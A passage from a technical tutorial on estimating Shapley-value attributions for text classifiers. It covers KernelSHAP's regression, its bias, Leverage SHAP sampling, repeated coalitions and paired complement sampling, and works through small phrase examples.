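KernelSHAP predicts v(S) by adding up one number for each player in S. These predictions can be exact for every coalition only if each player always has the same effect, which is rare in text. But with suitable weights on the coalitions, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published this result in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee built KernelSHAP on it in 2017.

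### The regression behind the Shapley values

Let βᵢ be the number for player i, and let ∅ be the empty coalition. The regression minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

on the condition that the βs add up to v(N) − v(∅). The binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of size s. The solution is βᵢ = φᵢ for every player.

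The weights w, known as the Shapley kernel, are largest for very small and very large coalitions. For 50 tokens, the 50 single-token coalitions have about 13 times the total weight of the 126 trillion coalitions with 25 tokens. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the regression must fit them exactly. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, turn this requirement into constraints, as above. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, mention the practical alternative of giving both coalitions a very large weight, such as one million.

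For "not very good", all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight, 1/6. Write a, b and c for the numbers of "not", "very" and "good". They must add up to −1, so the prediction for "very good", b + c, equals −1 − a. Matching its score of 4 would require a = −5, while matching the score of "not" alone would require a = −1. The other four coalitions pair up in the same way, so apart from the common weight the sum to minimise is

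$$(a+1)^2+(a+5)^2+b^2+(b-1)^2+(c-3)^2+c^2$$

The minimum is at the midpoints, a = −3, b = 0.5 and c = 1.5, which are the Shapley values. These midpoints happen to add up to −1, as the constraint requires. In a three-word game whose midpoints did not satisfy the constraint, imposing it would shift all three values by the same amount.

The fit is poor. The three numbers predict 2 for "very good", which scores 4, and −3 for "not", which scores −1. The theorem holds however bad the fit is, but these errors will matter when we use only a sample of the coalitions.

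To see why the theorem holds in general, note that w depends only on the size of a coalition, so the regression treats all players alike. This makes the equations easy to solve:

$$\beta_i=n\,(b_i-\bar b)+\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n},\qquad b_i=\sum_{S\ni i,\;S\neq N} w(|S|)\,[v(S)-v(\varnothing)]$$

where b̄ is the average of the bᵢ over all players. If we collect terms, v(S) has the coefficient (n−s)w(s) when i belongs to S and −s·w(s) when it does not. In the first case the factor n−s cancels, which leaves (s−1)!(n−s)!/n!. That is the Shapley weight for i joining the other members of S. In the second case s cancels and leaves minus the Shapley weight for i joining S. So βᵢ is the average output with i present minus the average output without it, which is the Shapley value. The last term of the formula supplies the shares of the full and empty coalitions, which the sum leaves out.

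### The KernelSHAP algorithm

1. Evaluate v(no players) and v(all players).
2. Draw a coalition size s between 1 and n−1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(n−s)), then choose s players at random.
3. Evaluate v for that coalition, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until m−2 coalitions have been drawn.
4. Find the βs that minimise the sum of squared errors on the sampled coalitions and add up to v(all players) − v(no players).

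Step 4 gives every draw the same weight because the sampling in step 2 already follows the kernel. With 50 tokens, about 23% of the draws contain a single token or all but one.

Covert and Lee give the solution in closed form. Represent each sampled coalition by a column z of n zeros and ones, with a one for each player present. Let Â be the average of zzᵀ over the sample and b̂ the average of z[v(S) − v(∅)]. Then

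$$\hat\beta=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(N)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The entry of Â for players i and j is the share of sampled coalitions that contain both. The fraction corrects the ordinary least-squares solution so that the estimates have the right total.

Suppose the sample for "not very good" consists of the coalitions "not", "good" and "very good". The first fits exactly with a = −1 and the third with a = −5, so the regression takes their average, a = −3. "Good" alone gives c = 3. The constraint then gives b = −1, so the estimates for "not", "very" and "good" are −3, −1 and 3.

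"Very" has a negative estimate even though adding it never lowers the score in this example. Permutation sampling could not produce that result, because it averages the observed changes in score when the word is added. In the regression, the estimates must sum to a fixed total, so errors in the other words' estimates carry over to the remaining word. An implausible sign for a token may therefore be an artefact of a small sample.

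In return, every evaluation helps estimate every token's value. This avoids the problem SVARM had with the 50-word review in which only "terrible" mattered. The model's output for that review is exactly additive, so KernelSHAP recovers all 50 values without error once the sampled subsets determine them.

The method takes m model evaluations, plus about mn² arithmetic operations to solve the regression. For n = 50 tokens and m = 1,000 evaluations, that is 2.5 million operations, which take negligible time compared with the roughly 17 seconds needed to run BERT. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the method also needs only the model's outputs, so it works without access to gradients.

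### Too few coalitions

The constraint leaves n−1 unknowns for n players, so the sample must supply at least n−1 independent equations, which is two for three words. If the sample is "not" and "good", the equations are a = −1 and c = 3, and the constraint forces b = −3. The estimates −1, 3 and −3 reproduce both sampled scores exactly, but the true values are −3, 1.5 and 0.5. Any two independent equations can be fitted perfectly here, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

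A sample consisting of the coalitions "not" and "very good" fails differently. Both coalitions constrain only a, which comes out at −3. The values for the other two words must then add up to 2, but the sample doesn't determine how to split it, because the matrix of sampled coalitions is rank-deficient. "Very" could have 0 and "good" 2, or the reverse, or 100 and −98.

Software usually returns an answer anyway, and the answer depends on a convention:

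- A minimum-norm solution picks the numbers with the smallest sum of squares, so "very" and "good" each get 1. Musco and Witter adopt this rule. Tokens that the sample cannot tell apart receive equal values.
- A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squares to the quantity being minimised. With a multiplier of 1, the estimates become −1.86, 0.43 and 0.43. The tie is broken in the same way, but the penalty also pulls "not" towards the others, although the sample did determine its value.
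- An L1 penalty adds up absolute values instead, and tends to set some estimates to exactly zero. Here it cannot even break the tie, since 0 and 2 have the same total as 1 and 1. The result depends on the solver.

The SHAP library, where most people encounter KernelSHAP, offers an L1 penalty. With the penalty on, a zero can mean that the token has no effect or that the penalty removed a small one. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) switched it off when they compared estimators in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, which is sensible when the goal is Shapley values rather than a short list of tokens.

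Sampling exactly n−1 coalitions is rarely enough. With 50 tokens, the coalition that contains only "film" and the coalition that lacks only "film" both give an equation for "film" alone, so drawing both, or either one twice, makes one draw redundant. In about two out of three samples of 49 KernelSHAP draws, this happens for at least one token, and the coefficients are then undetermined. The risk falls quickly as the sample grows, but *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that it never reaches zero when the draws are independent. The problem is easy to detect because standard software can report the rank of the sampled matrix.

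A full-rank sample can still give very poor estimates, as in the example with "not" and "good". With only n−1 equations, any difference between the model and a linear function goes entirely into the coefficients. Extra equations let the errors partly cancel. Musco and Witter start their experiments at 5n evaluations, or 250 for a text of 50 tokens, and go up to 160n.

### Bias, and the price of removing it

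Covert and Lee show that KernelSHAP is consistent if v is bounded. As the sample grows, Â and b̂ approach their true values, so the estimates approach the Shapley values. The estimates may still be biased at a finite sample size. Â and b̂ are each correct on average, but the solution multiplies the inverse of Â by b̂, and both are computed from the same random coalitions, so the average of the product is generally not the product of the averages.

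The three-word example shows how undetermined samples contribute to this. If we draw two of the six coalitions at random, with repeats allowed, and use the minimum-norm rule, both draws concern the same word a third of the time, and the other two words then get equal values. The rule pulls the estimates towards an equal division of the total, so the estimate for "not", averaged over all possible draws, is −2.56 instead of −3.

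Covert and Lee also constructed an unbiased version. Nobody has to estimate A, because the sampling probabilities are known. They keep the exact A and estimate only b. Because A treats all players alike, the solution simplifies to

$$\bar\beta_i=2H_{n-1}\Bigl(\bar b_i-\frac1n\sum_j \bar b_j\Bigr)+\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}$$

where b̄ᵢ is the average of v(S) over the sample, counting zero whenever i is absent, and H is the harmonic sum from SVARM's error bound. Every part of this formula is correct on average, so the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. There is no matrix to invert, and the arithmetic falls from about mn² to mn operations.

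The unbiased version is noisier than ordinary KernelSHAP. In the "terrible" review with 4,902 evaluations, the word "film" would typically get a value about 0.12 above or below zero, much the same error as with SVARM. Ordinary KernelSHAP would give it exactly zero. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. The unbiased version's error depends on how much the output varies. In ordinary KernelSHAP, the regression accounts for the additive part of the output, so with large samples only the rest contributes to the error.

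To measure the trade-off, Covert and Lee ran both estimators 250 times on one prediction from a census income data set. Variance accounted for nearly all of the error in both. KernelSHAP had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased estimator. They found the same pattern on further predictions and two other data sets. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found the same ranking on most of their data. They improved the unbiased type of estimator by first subtracting an equal share of the total for each token present, but regression still tended to do better.

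KernelSHAP is therefore the better choice for explaining a single text. Bias is a greater concern when attributions are averaged over thousands of texts, with few evaluations for each, because averaging reduces variance but does not remove a consistent bias.

### Leverage SHAP: drawing every size equally often

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weight in the regression. Musco and Witter call this a heuristic, because a coalition's weight only partly determines how informative it is. In a 50-token text, a coalition of one token separates that token from the other 49 but gives no information about how those 49 differ, whereas a coalition of 25 tokens separates half the text from the other half.

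Regression theory has a measure that combines both aspects, the leverage score. For a row x of a matrix X it is

$$\ell=x\,(X^{\top}X)^{+}x^{\top}$$

where the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which also works for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. A high score means that the fit relies heavily on that row, because few others carry the same information. Computing the scores normally requires the whole matrix, and here the matrix has 2ⁿ−2 rows. Musco and Witter found that they have a simple formula:

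1. Subtract an equal share of the total from every βᵢ. The remaining parts add up to zero, so the constraint disappears.
2. The row for a coalition S of size s becomes √w(s) times a column that has 1−s/n for each player present and −s/n for each player absent. The squares of those entries add up to s(n−s)/n.
3. Because all players are alike, XᵀX only scales such rows by 1/n, and its pseudoinverse scales them by n.
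4. The leverage score is therefore n · w(s) · s(n−s)/n = w(s)·s(n−s), and inserting w(s) gives

$$\ell_S=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

A coalition's leverage score is one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, so the scores for each size sum to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing a size uniformly from 1 to n−1 and then choosing that many tokens at random.

Leverage SHAP changes step 2 of KernelSHAP by drawing every coalition size s from 1 to n−1 equally often. This draws middle-sized coalitions more often than their kernel weights would, so the regression compensates by multiplying each squared error by 1/(s(n−s)). For 50 tokens, the share of draws with only one token present or only one missing falls from 23% to 4%. The probability that a draw includes exactly one of two given tokens, which helps to distinguish their effects, rises from 22% to 35%. For three tokens,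 the two methods are the same because KernelSHAP already draws both sizes equally often.

### What the theory guarantees

Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP, with

$$m=O\!\left(n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)$$

evaluations, returns estimates whose weighted squared error over all coalitions is at most 1+ε times that of the true Shapley values, with probability at least 1−δ. The first term ensures that the sample pins down the coefficients, and the second controls how accurately it does so. For fixed ε and δ, the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens. The O hides a constant, however, so nobody can insert n = 50 and read off a budget.

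The guarantee concerns how well the estimates predict v, while the user wants to know how far they are from the Shapley values. Musco and Witter connect the two through a misfit factor γ:

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

Computing γ starts by subtracting from each v(S) the value of the empty input and an equal share of the total for each token present. Differences between the tokens' Shapley values explain part of what remains, and the rest is misfit. γ is the weighted sum of squares of the misfit divided by the weighted sum of squares of the explained part, so it is zero for a purely additive model. For "not very good", the sums are 13/6 for the misfit and 67/18 for the explained part, which makes γ about 0.58. With ε = 0.1, the squared errors would add up to at most 0.67, while the squared Shapley values add up to 11.5.

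In four tabular data sets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and at least three quarters of the predictions in each had a γ below 1. When Musco and Witter constructed artificial games with larger γ, the errors of all the regression estimators they tested rose, so γ reflects a real difficulty. Calculating γ requires evaluating every coalition, which is infeasible for a text of 50 tokens. A text full of negations and idioms could well have a higher γ than the tabular data.

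The inequality bounds the sum of the errors, which doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for each token. If a token's Shapley value is small, its estimate can be several times too large or have the wrong sign. No efficient method can rule this out for every game. For example, a model's output might be zero for every coalition except possibly one. Whether a token's value is exactly zero then depends on whether that coalition exists, and finding it may require trying nearly all 2ⁿ coalitions.

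Until 2025 KernelSHAP itself had no such guarantee for finite samples. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues supplied one by treating KernelSHAP, its unbiased version and Leverage SHAP as special cases of the same calculation. Under their bounds, KernelSHAP needs more evaluations than Leverage SHAP in the worst case, by a factor of order log n. It can also need fewer, by a factor of as much as order n/log n, when most of the misfit occurs in very small and very large coalitions. On an artificial model they constructed to have this property, KernelSHAP's sampling performed clearly better.

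That case is plausible for text, since a classifier might behave strangely mainly on nearly empty inputs. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues leave open whether neural networks show the pattern. They also propose a compromise that samples by the geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities. Up to a constant factor, its bound is never worse than Leverage SHAP's and can be better by a factor of √n.

### How much Leverage SHAP improves on KernelSHAP

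Musco and Witter compared Leverage SHAP with the SHAP library's KernelSHAP on eight tabular data sets. The models were collections of 100 decision trees, for which an algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values even with many features. They used between 5n and 160n evaluations, ran each setting 100 times and measured error as the squared error divided by the sum of squared Shapley values. On average, Leverage SHAP had half the library's error, excluding settings with enough evaluations to cover every coalition.

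This average combines very different results for small and large problems. On the California housing data, which have eight features, Leverage SHAP had 5 to 9% of the library's error. On the four data sets with the most features, which are closer in size to a text, it had 49 to 75%, or about 64% on average. Squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so the library would need about one and a half times as many evaluations to match Leverage SHAP's average error on these four data sets.

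The library and Leverage SHAP differ in several details, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of drawing sizes uniformly. The same experiments include a pair of estimators that better isolates it. Both drew coalitions with replacement and evaluated each one together with its complement, but one used sampling probabilities from the Shapley kernel and the other drew sizes uniformly. At 10n evaluations, drawing sizes uniformly reduced the mean error by 38 to 47% on the four large data sets and by 4 to 27% on the small ones. So for larger inputs, the change in sampling probabilities explains most of the gain.

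Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also found uniform sizes more accurate than kernel sampling on tabular data. Their results on images were less clear. With 784 pixels as players and 100,000 samples, the library's KernelSHAP ranked the pixels in almost the correct order, and the other estimators did no better on measures of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues suggest that evaluating the smallest and largest coalitions first may have helped the library.

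Leverage SHAP's advantage also shrinks when the model's outputs are random. Musco and Witter added noise to every evaluation, as happens when a language model picks its words at random. Leverage SHAP usually remained ahead at low and moderate noise levels, but the library caught up at the highest levels and was sometimes slightly better. The formulas suggest this is because uniform sizes reduce only the error from the misfit. If the noise is equally large in every evaluation, it adds the same variance whether we draw coalitions by the kernel or by leverage.

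All of these experiments used decision trees, because their exact Shapley values are available. The derivation of the leverage scores does not depend on the model, so sampling subset sizes uniformly is a reasonable default for text, but how much it improves the estimates for text is less certain.

### Repeated coalitions

The original KernelSHAP samples coalitions with replacement, so it can draw the same one several times. With 50 tokens, about 228 of 1,000 draws have exactly one token present or exactly one missing. Only 100 such coalitions exist, and about 90 of them appear, so about 138 of these draws are repeats. Storing the results avoids repeating the forward passes, but a repeated draw adds no information unless the model's output is random.

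Sampling without replacement uses each coalition at most once, so the error disappears once all of them have been evaluated. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty with statistical methods for finite populations, in which the variance shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole population.

The SHAP library avoids many repeats by including all coalitions of a given size, starting with the smallest and largest. According to Olsen and Jullum, it includes a size once the budget is large enough that each coalition of that size would be drawn at least once on average. For 50 tokens, a budget of about 440 coalitions is enough to include all those with one token present or one missing. Adding those with two present or two missing requires a budget of about 16,400.

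Leverage SHAP evaluates the same number of coalitions of each size, unless a size has too few. With 50 tokens and 1,000 evaluations, that is about 20 coalitions of each size. It needs about 2,450 evaluations to cover all 50 single-token coalitions.

Sampling without replacement typically halved Leverage SHAP's error on the small data sets, and the gain grew as m approached 2ⁿ. It made little difference on the large ones. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found regression slightly more accurate with replacement on some data sets. For a text of more than about 20 tokens, avoiding repeats mainly prevents wasteful re-evaluation of the few very small and very large coalitions.

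Repeats also affect the weights. In the usual implementation, a coalition drawn five times counts five times as much as one drawn once, although the Shapley kernel gives coalitions of equal size equal weight. Olsen and Jullum remove this source of randomness. They replace the number of times a coalition came up with the number expected, given that it came up at all. If p is the coalition's probability in one draw and L the number of draws, its weight is proportional to

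$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^L}$$

With 50 tokens and 1,000 draws, every single-token coalition in the sample counts as 2.54 draws, whether it was drawn once or five times, while a 25-token coalition counts as one. Using the kernel weights w directly would be a mistake, because each sampled 25-token coalition represents trillions of unsampled ones. Olsen and Jullum found that using w directly performed poorly unless the sample included nearly all coalitions.

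They tested the new weights on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on a wine-quality data set with 11. Their best version needed 5 to 50% fewer coalitions than the SHAP library to reach the same accuracy. That version also corrects an inconsistency in how the library pairs coalitions with their complements, which arises only when the number of features is even. The wine data has an odd number of features, so the improvement there came from the weights.

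Longer texts probably benefit much less. With 50 tokens and 1,000 evaluations, the library includes every coalition with one token present or one missing, and only about four of the remaining draws are repeats. Nearly all the weights are therefore already equal, so replacing them with their expected values changes very little.

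## Why sampling complements improves both estimators

Paired sampling is a small change to either estimator, and on larger inputs it reduces the error far more than drawing coalition sizes uniformly does. With paired sampling, KernelSHAP evaluates v on each sampled coalition S and on its complement, the players that S leaves out. In "not very good", the complement of "not" is "very good". Permutation sampling also evaluates v on complementary pairs, by following each random ordering with its reverse. The last two tokens of an ordering are the first two of its reverse, and so on, so the reverse passes through the complements of the original ordering's coalitions.

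Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling for KernelSHAP, and the SHAP library uses it. Pairing requires no extra model evaluations if we halve the number of random draws. For a text of 50 tokens, 50 orderings and their reverses take the same 4,902 evaluations as 100 separate orderings.

### An exact answer from six evaluations

Take the ordering "not, very, good" and its reverse, with the scores from the original example:

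| Ordering | v along the way | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 0, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| good, very, not | 0, 3, 4, −1 | −5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | −3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The averages are the exact Shapley values. Neither ordering comes close on its own.

The regression gives the same result. Suppose KernelSHAP samples "not" and "good" and adds their complements, "very good" and "not very". The letters a, b and c again stand for the three words. "Not" and "very good" lead to a = −3, as before. "Good" gives c = 3 and "not very" gives c = 0, so the regression takes the average, c = 1.5. The three numbers must add up to −1, so b = 0.5. Without the complements, "not" and "good" gave a = −1, b = −3 and c = 3.

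The two calculations agree because they use the same four intermediate coalitions. The agreement holds for any model and any number of tokens. The intermediate coalitions along one ordering and their complements form n−1 pairs, just enough to determine the regression's n−1 unknowns. Each pair fixes the sum of the coefficients for the tokens that have joined so far. Subtracting one sum from the next gives a token's coefficient, which equals the average of its two marginal contributions. The estimators differ only when KernelSHAP draws coalitions that do not lie along a single ordering.

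### Interactions between two tokens cancel out

The example works so well because its words interact only in pairs. "Not" alone scores −1 and "good" alone scores 3, but together they score −2 instead of 2, an interaction of −4. "Very" and "good" have an interaction of 1, and "not" and "very" have none. The individual scores and these interactions add up to −1, the score of the whole phrase, so there is no three-way interaction.

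In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich prove that both paired estimators are exact for every such game, however many players it has. Write aᵢ for the effect of token i on its own and aᵢⱼ for its interaction with token j. The Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i=a_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}a_{ij}$$

In an ordering, token i receives its own effect plus its pairwise interactions with the tokens before it. In the reversed ordering, it receives the same effect plus its interactions with the tokens that originally came after it. Each other token precedes i in exactly one of the two orderings, so their average includes half of each pairwise interaction, as the Shapley formula requires. This result for orderings already appeared in the SHAP library's manual, but Mayer and Wüthrich could find no published proof.

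The result for KernelSHAP is new. Sampling a coalition S gives the regression a target of v(S) − v(∅) for the sum of its members' coefficients, and sampling its complement gives a target of v(N) − v(N∖S) for the same sum. The first target includes the interactions within S but not those between S and the remaining tokens, while the second includes both in full. The regression averages the two targets and so counts half of every interaction between S and the remaining tokens, which gives exactly the sum of the Shapley values in S. Any n−1 linearly independent coalitions, together with their complements, are then enough to recover the Shapley values.

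For a text of 50 tokens, either method needs 100 evaluations, including the empty and the full input. That is too few to determine each of the 1,225 possible pair interactions separately, but it is enough for the Shapley values, because each one depends on the interactions only through a sum.

Pairing raises the minimum number of evaluations the regression needs. A coalition and its complement constrain the same combination of coefficients, so evaluating both adds only one independent equation. For 50 tokens, KernelSHAP therefore needs at least 98 intermediate evaluations with pairing, compared with 49 without it. With fewer than 98, a paired sample always leaves some coefficients undetermined.

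### A joint effect of three tokens

If the score of "not very good" rises from −1 to 2 and the other seven scores stay the same, this adds an interaction of 3 that appears only when all three words are present. The Shapley value divides it equally among the words, so the true values become −2, 1.5 and 2.5.

The ordering "not, very, good" now gives contributions of −1, 0 and 3 to the three words, and its reverse gives −2, 1 and 3. Their averages are −1.5, 0.5 and 3. A three-way interaction goes entirely to whichever of the three tokens joins last, so "good" receives it in the first ordering and "not" receives it in the reverse, while "very" is in the middle both times and receives none of it. The regression on the same four coalitions produces the same error.

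Sampling more pairs corrects the error. The three words have three possible pairs of an ordering and its reverse, one with each word in the middle, and averaging over all three pairs gives the exact values.

### Keeping errors inside one part of a text

Suppose a classifier scores two sentences separately and adds the results. Adding a token changes only the score of its own sentence, so the contributions of a sentence's tokens add up to that sentence's full effect in every ordering, however the two sentences are interleaved. Mayer and Wüthrich call this additive recovery. Permutation sampling has this property even with a single unpaired ordering. If the tokens in one of the sentences interact only in pairs, one paired ordering also gives the exact Shapley value of each of those tokens.

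KernelSHAP can carry an error from one part of a text into another. Extend the altered example to "not very good film", and suppose the classifier ignores "film" completely. Sample "not", "very" and "good" with their complements. The regression is fully determined, and its estimates are:

| | not | very | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Paired KernelSHAP | −1.5 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 |

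KernelSHAP's estimate for each of the three active words is 0.5 too high because of their joint interaction. The estimates must add up to 2, so "film" gets −1.5. With the same number of evaluations, sampling orderings gives "film" exactly 0, whichever orderings are drawn. Larger samples reduce KernelSHAP's error, but a word with no effect can still get a nonzero score.

Mayer and Wüthrich demonstrate the difference with a five-player game. Players 1 and 2 have only a pair interaction, and the other three contribute through an exponential function that creates higher-order interactions among them. One paired ordering gives:

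| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
| One paired ordering | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |

The estimates for the first two players are exact, and those for the other three add up to the correct total of 0.2719. Paired KernelSHAP gives player 1 a value of −0.8593 using 100 random coalitions and their complements.

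This proves that KernelSHAP lacks the property, but it is weak evidence of which estimator is better. The paired ordering gives player 4 about two and a half times its true value. KernelSHAP's error for player 1 is only about 5%, and it is avoidable. A five-player game has 30 intermediate coalitions, so 100 random pairs will usually include all of them. The remaining error comes from weighting each coalition by how often it was sampled.

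Additive recovery is most useful for totals. If the sentences of a review barely affect each other, a few orderings will give good estimates for whole sentences, while estimates for single words will need many more. We can check this assumption by adding up each sentence's contributions within each ordering. If the totals vary noticeably between orderings, the model combines information across sentences.

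### The odd and even parts of a model's output

Exactness for pair interactions is a special case of a more general result. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, split the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The value v(S) is the sum of an odd part and an even part. Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

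The proof takes a few lines. Collect the terms of the Shapley formula for player i. If S contains i and has s members, the coefficient of v(S) is (s−1)!(n−s)!/n!. If a coalition T lacks i and has t members, the coefficient of v(T) is −t!(n−t−1)!/n!. The complement of S lacks i and has t = n−s members, so its coefficient is −(n−s)!(s−1)!/n!, the same number with the opposite sign. Hence

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr]$$

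The even part has the same value for S and its complement, so it drops out of every bracket.

With the original scores, the split looks like this:

| Coalition and complement | v of each | Odd part of the first | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| not / very good | −1, 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| very / not good | 0, −2 | 1 | −1 |
| good / not very | 3, −1 | 2 | 1 |
| not very good / none | −1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

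The odd part is additive here. It starts at 0.5 for the empty coalition, and adding a word changes it by that word's Shapley value. KernelSHAP's predictions for the complements "not" and "very good" were both too low by 2, so the error is entirely in the even part and does not affect the Shapley values.

An unpaired regression can't tell the two kinds of misfit apart, so the even part acts as noise in its estimates. Pairing separates them. Let r and q be the odd and even parts of the prediction error for S. The errors for S and its complement are then r + q and −r + q, and their squares add up to

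$$(r+q)^2+(-r+q)^2=2r^2+2q^2$$

When each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the cross terms between the even and odd parts of the residual cancel in KernelSHAP's squared error. The efficiency constraint fixes the even part of the prediction, so the coefficients affect only the odd part of the residual, r. The even part of the residual therefore has no effect on the fitted coefficients.

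Fumagalli and colleagues write v as a weighted sum of functions, one for each set of tokens T, to see which interactions drop out. Each function equals 1 if an even number of the tokens in T are present and −1 otherwise. The function belongs to the odd part if T has an odd number of tokens and to the even part otherwise. Adding a term for every pair of tokens to a paired regression therefore doesn't change the estimated Shapley values. Their estimator, OddSHAP, adds only terms from the odd part.

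Suppose a text contains four negations and the model's output is 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Every coalition then has the same output as its complement, so all four Shapley values are zero. A single ordering gives contributions of 1, −1, 1 and −1, but averaging these with the contributions from the reverse ordering gives exactly zero for each token.

With three negations, a subset and its complement always give opposite outputs, and each token's Shapley value is 1/3. Every ordering assigns contributions of 1, −1 and 1 to its first, second and third tokens, so reversing it leaves each token's contribution unchanged. Pairing therefore doubles the computation per draw without improving the estimate.

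If the paired estimates are the same for every possible full-rank sample, this shows only that the odd part is additive. Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using it as a test that the model has no interactions beyond pairs. The four-negation game passes that test because its estimates are always zero, even though its output depends on all four tokens jointly. Estimates that differ do prove that some interaction involves at least three tokens.

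### How much pairing reduces the error

Musco and Witter tested regression with and without pairing at the same number of evaluations. With 10n evaluations, the mean squared errors, relative to the sum of squared Shapley values, were as follows on their four largest data sets:

| Data set | Kernel sizes, unpaired | Kernel sizes, paired | Uniform sizes, unpaired | Uniform sizes, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
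| Correlated | 0.0471 | 0.0105 | 0.0308 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 0.0269 | 0.0043 | 0.0161 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0077 | 0.0332 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0257 | 0.0672 | 0.0139 |

Pairing reduced the error by a factor of 4.5 to 7. On three smaller data sets, the factor for uniform sizes ranged from 10 to 50. At every other budget tested, the factor was roughly four or more, except where the evaluations already covered all coalitions.

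The table also shows that pairing is the improvement to make first. KernelSHAP with pairing had less than half the error of Leverage SHAP without it on all four data sets. A fourfold reduction in squared error is equivalent to using about four times as many evaluations.

Covert and Lee measured how many samples KernelSHAP needed to reach a fixed accuracy on four other data sets. Without pairing, it needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many samples as with pairing, and about 9 times as many on average. Pairing helped least for a logistic regression on 100 genes, which was the closest of the four to a long text in number of players.

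The odd and even parts explain why the gain varies so much. Take the difference between v(S) and the straight line given by the true Shapley values, and let O and E be the suitably weighted mean squares of its odd and even parts. Without pairing, both parts act as noise in m equations. With pairing, only the odd part does, but there are just m/2 separate equations. For large samples, this gives

$$\frac{\text{squared error without pairing}}{\text{squared error with pairing}}\approx\frac12\left(1+\frac{E}{O}\right)$$

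Pairing therefore helps when the even misfit is larger than the odd misfit. The gains of 4.5 to 7 in the table would correspond to an even misfit 8 to 13 times as large. If there is no even misfit, pairing doubles the squared error. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never makes KernelSHAP less precise in large samples, but they compare n pairs with n single coalitions, and the pairs take twice as many evaluations.

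If the model's answers contain random noise that is independent and equally large for every coalition, the noise divides equally between the two parts, so pairing doesn't change the error it causes.

### When pairing helps little

Pairing helps least when the odd part contains strong interactions among three or more tokens. Three negations are an extreme case, but a more ordinary one is a classifier whose output changes only when enough evidence is present. Suppose five words each support "positive", and the output is 1 if at least three of them are present and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of a coalition and its complement contains at least three of the words, so their outputs always sum to 1. In an ordering, the third of these words to join receives all the credit, and it is also third in the reverse, so both orderings give the same estimate. A classifier's probability for a class can behave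 much like this if it starts near 0, ends near 1 and rises steeply in between. Using log-odds may avoid the problem.

Musco and Witter used decision trees, so their fourfold gain may not carry over to language models. Fumagalli and colleagues found that in most of their tree models, interactions weakened rapidly as they involved more features. But interactions among five or more players remained substantial in an image classifier and in DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews.

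Pairing still improved accuracy on every data set they compared, including the film reviews. However, those tests used a regression with many interaction terms instead of KernelSHAP's linear model. The review excerpts also had only 14 tokens, and 10,000 evaluations cover well over half of the 16,384 possible coalitions. The size of the gain for a 50-token text remains uncertain.

Pairing is still a sensible default, because a twofold loss in the worst case is small compared with the gains in these experiments. After a paired regression, the existing model evaluations are enough to check whether pairing was worthwhile. Within each pair, half the difference between the two prediction errors estimates the odd misfit, and half their sum estimates the even misfit. If the half-differences are typically larger than the half-sums, unpaired coalitions would probably have been more accurate. The check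 needs many more pairs than tokens, since a regression with few pairs can fit the odd part almost perfectly by chance.

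## Counting the running time as the sequence grows

Pairing reduces the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy. The running time also depends on how long each evaluation takes, which grows with the text. For either estimator,

$$\text{time}=m\,R\,T(L)+\text{time for the final arithmetic}$$

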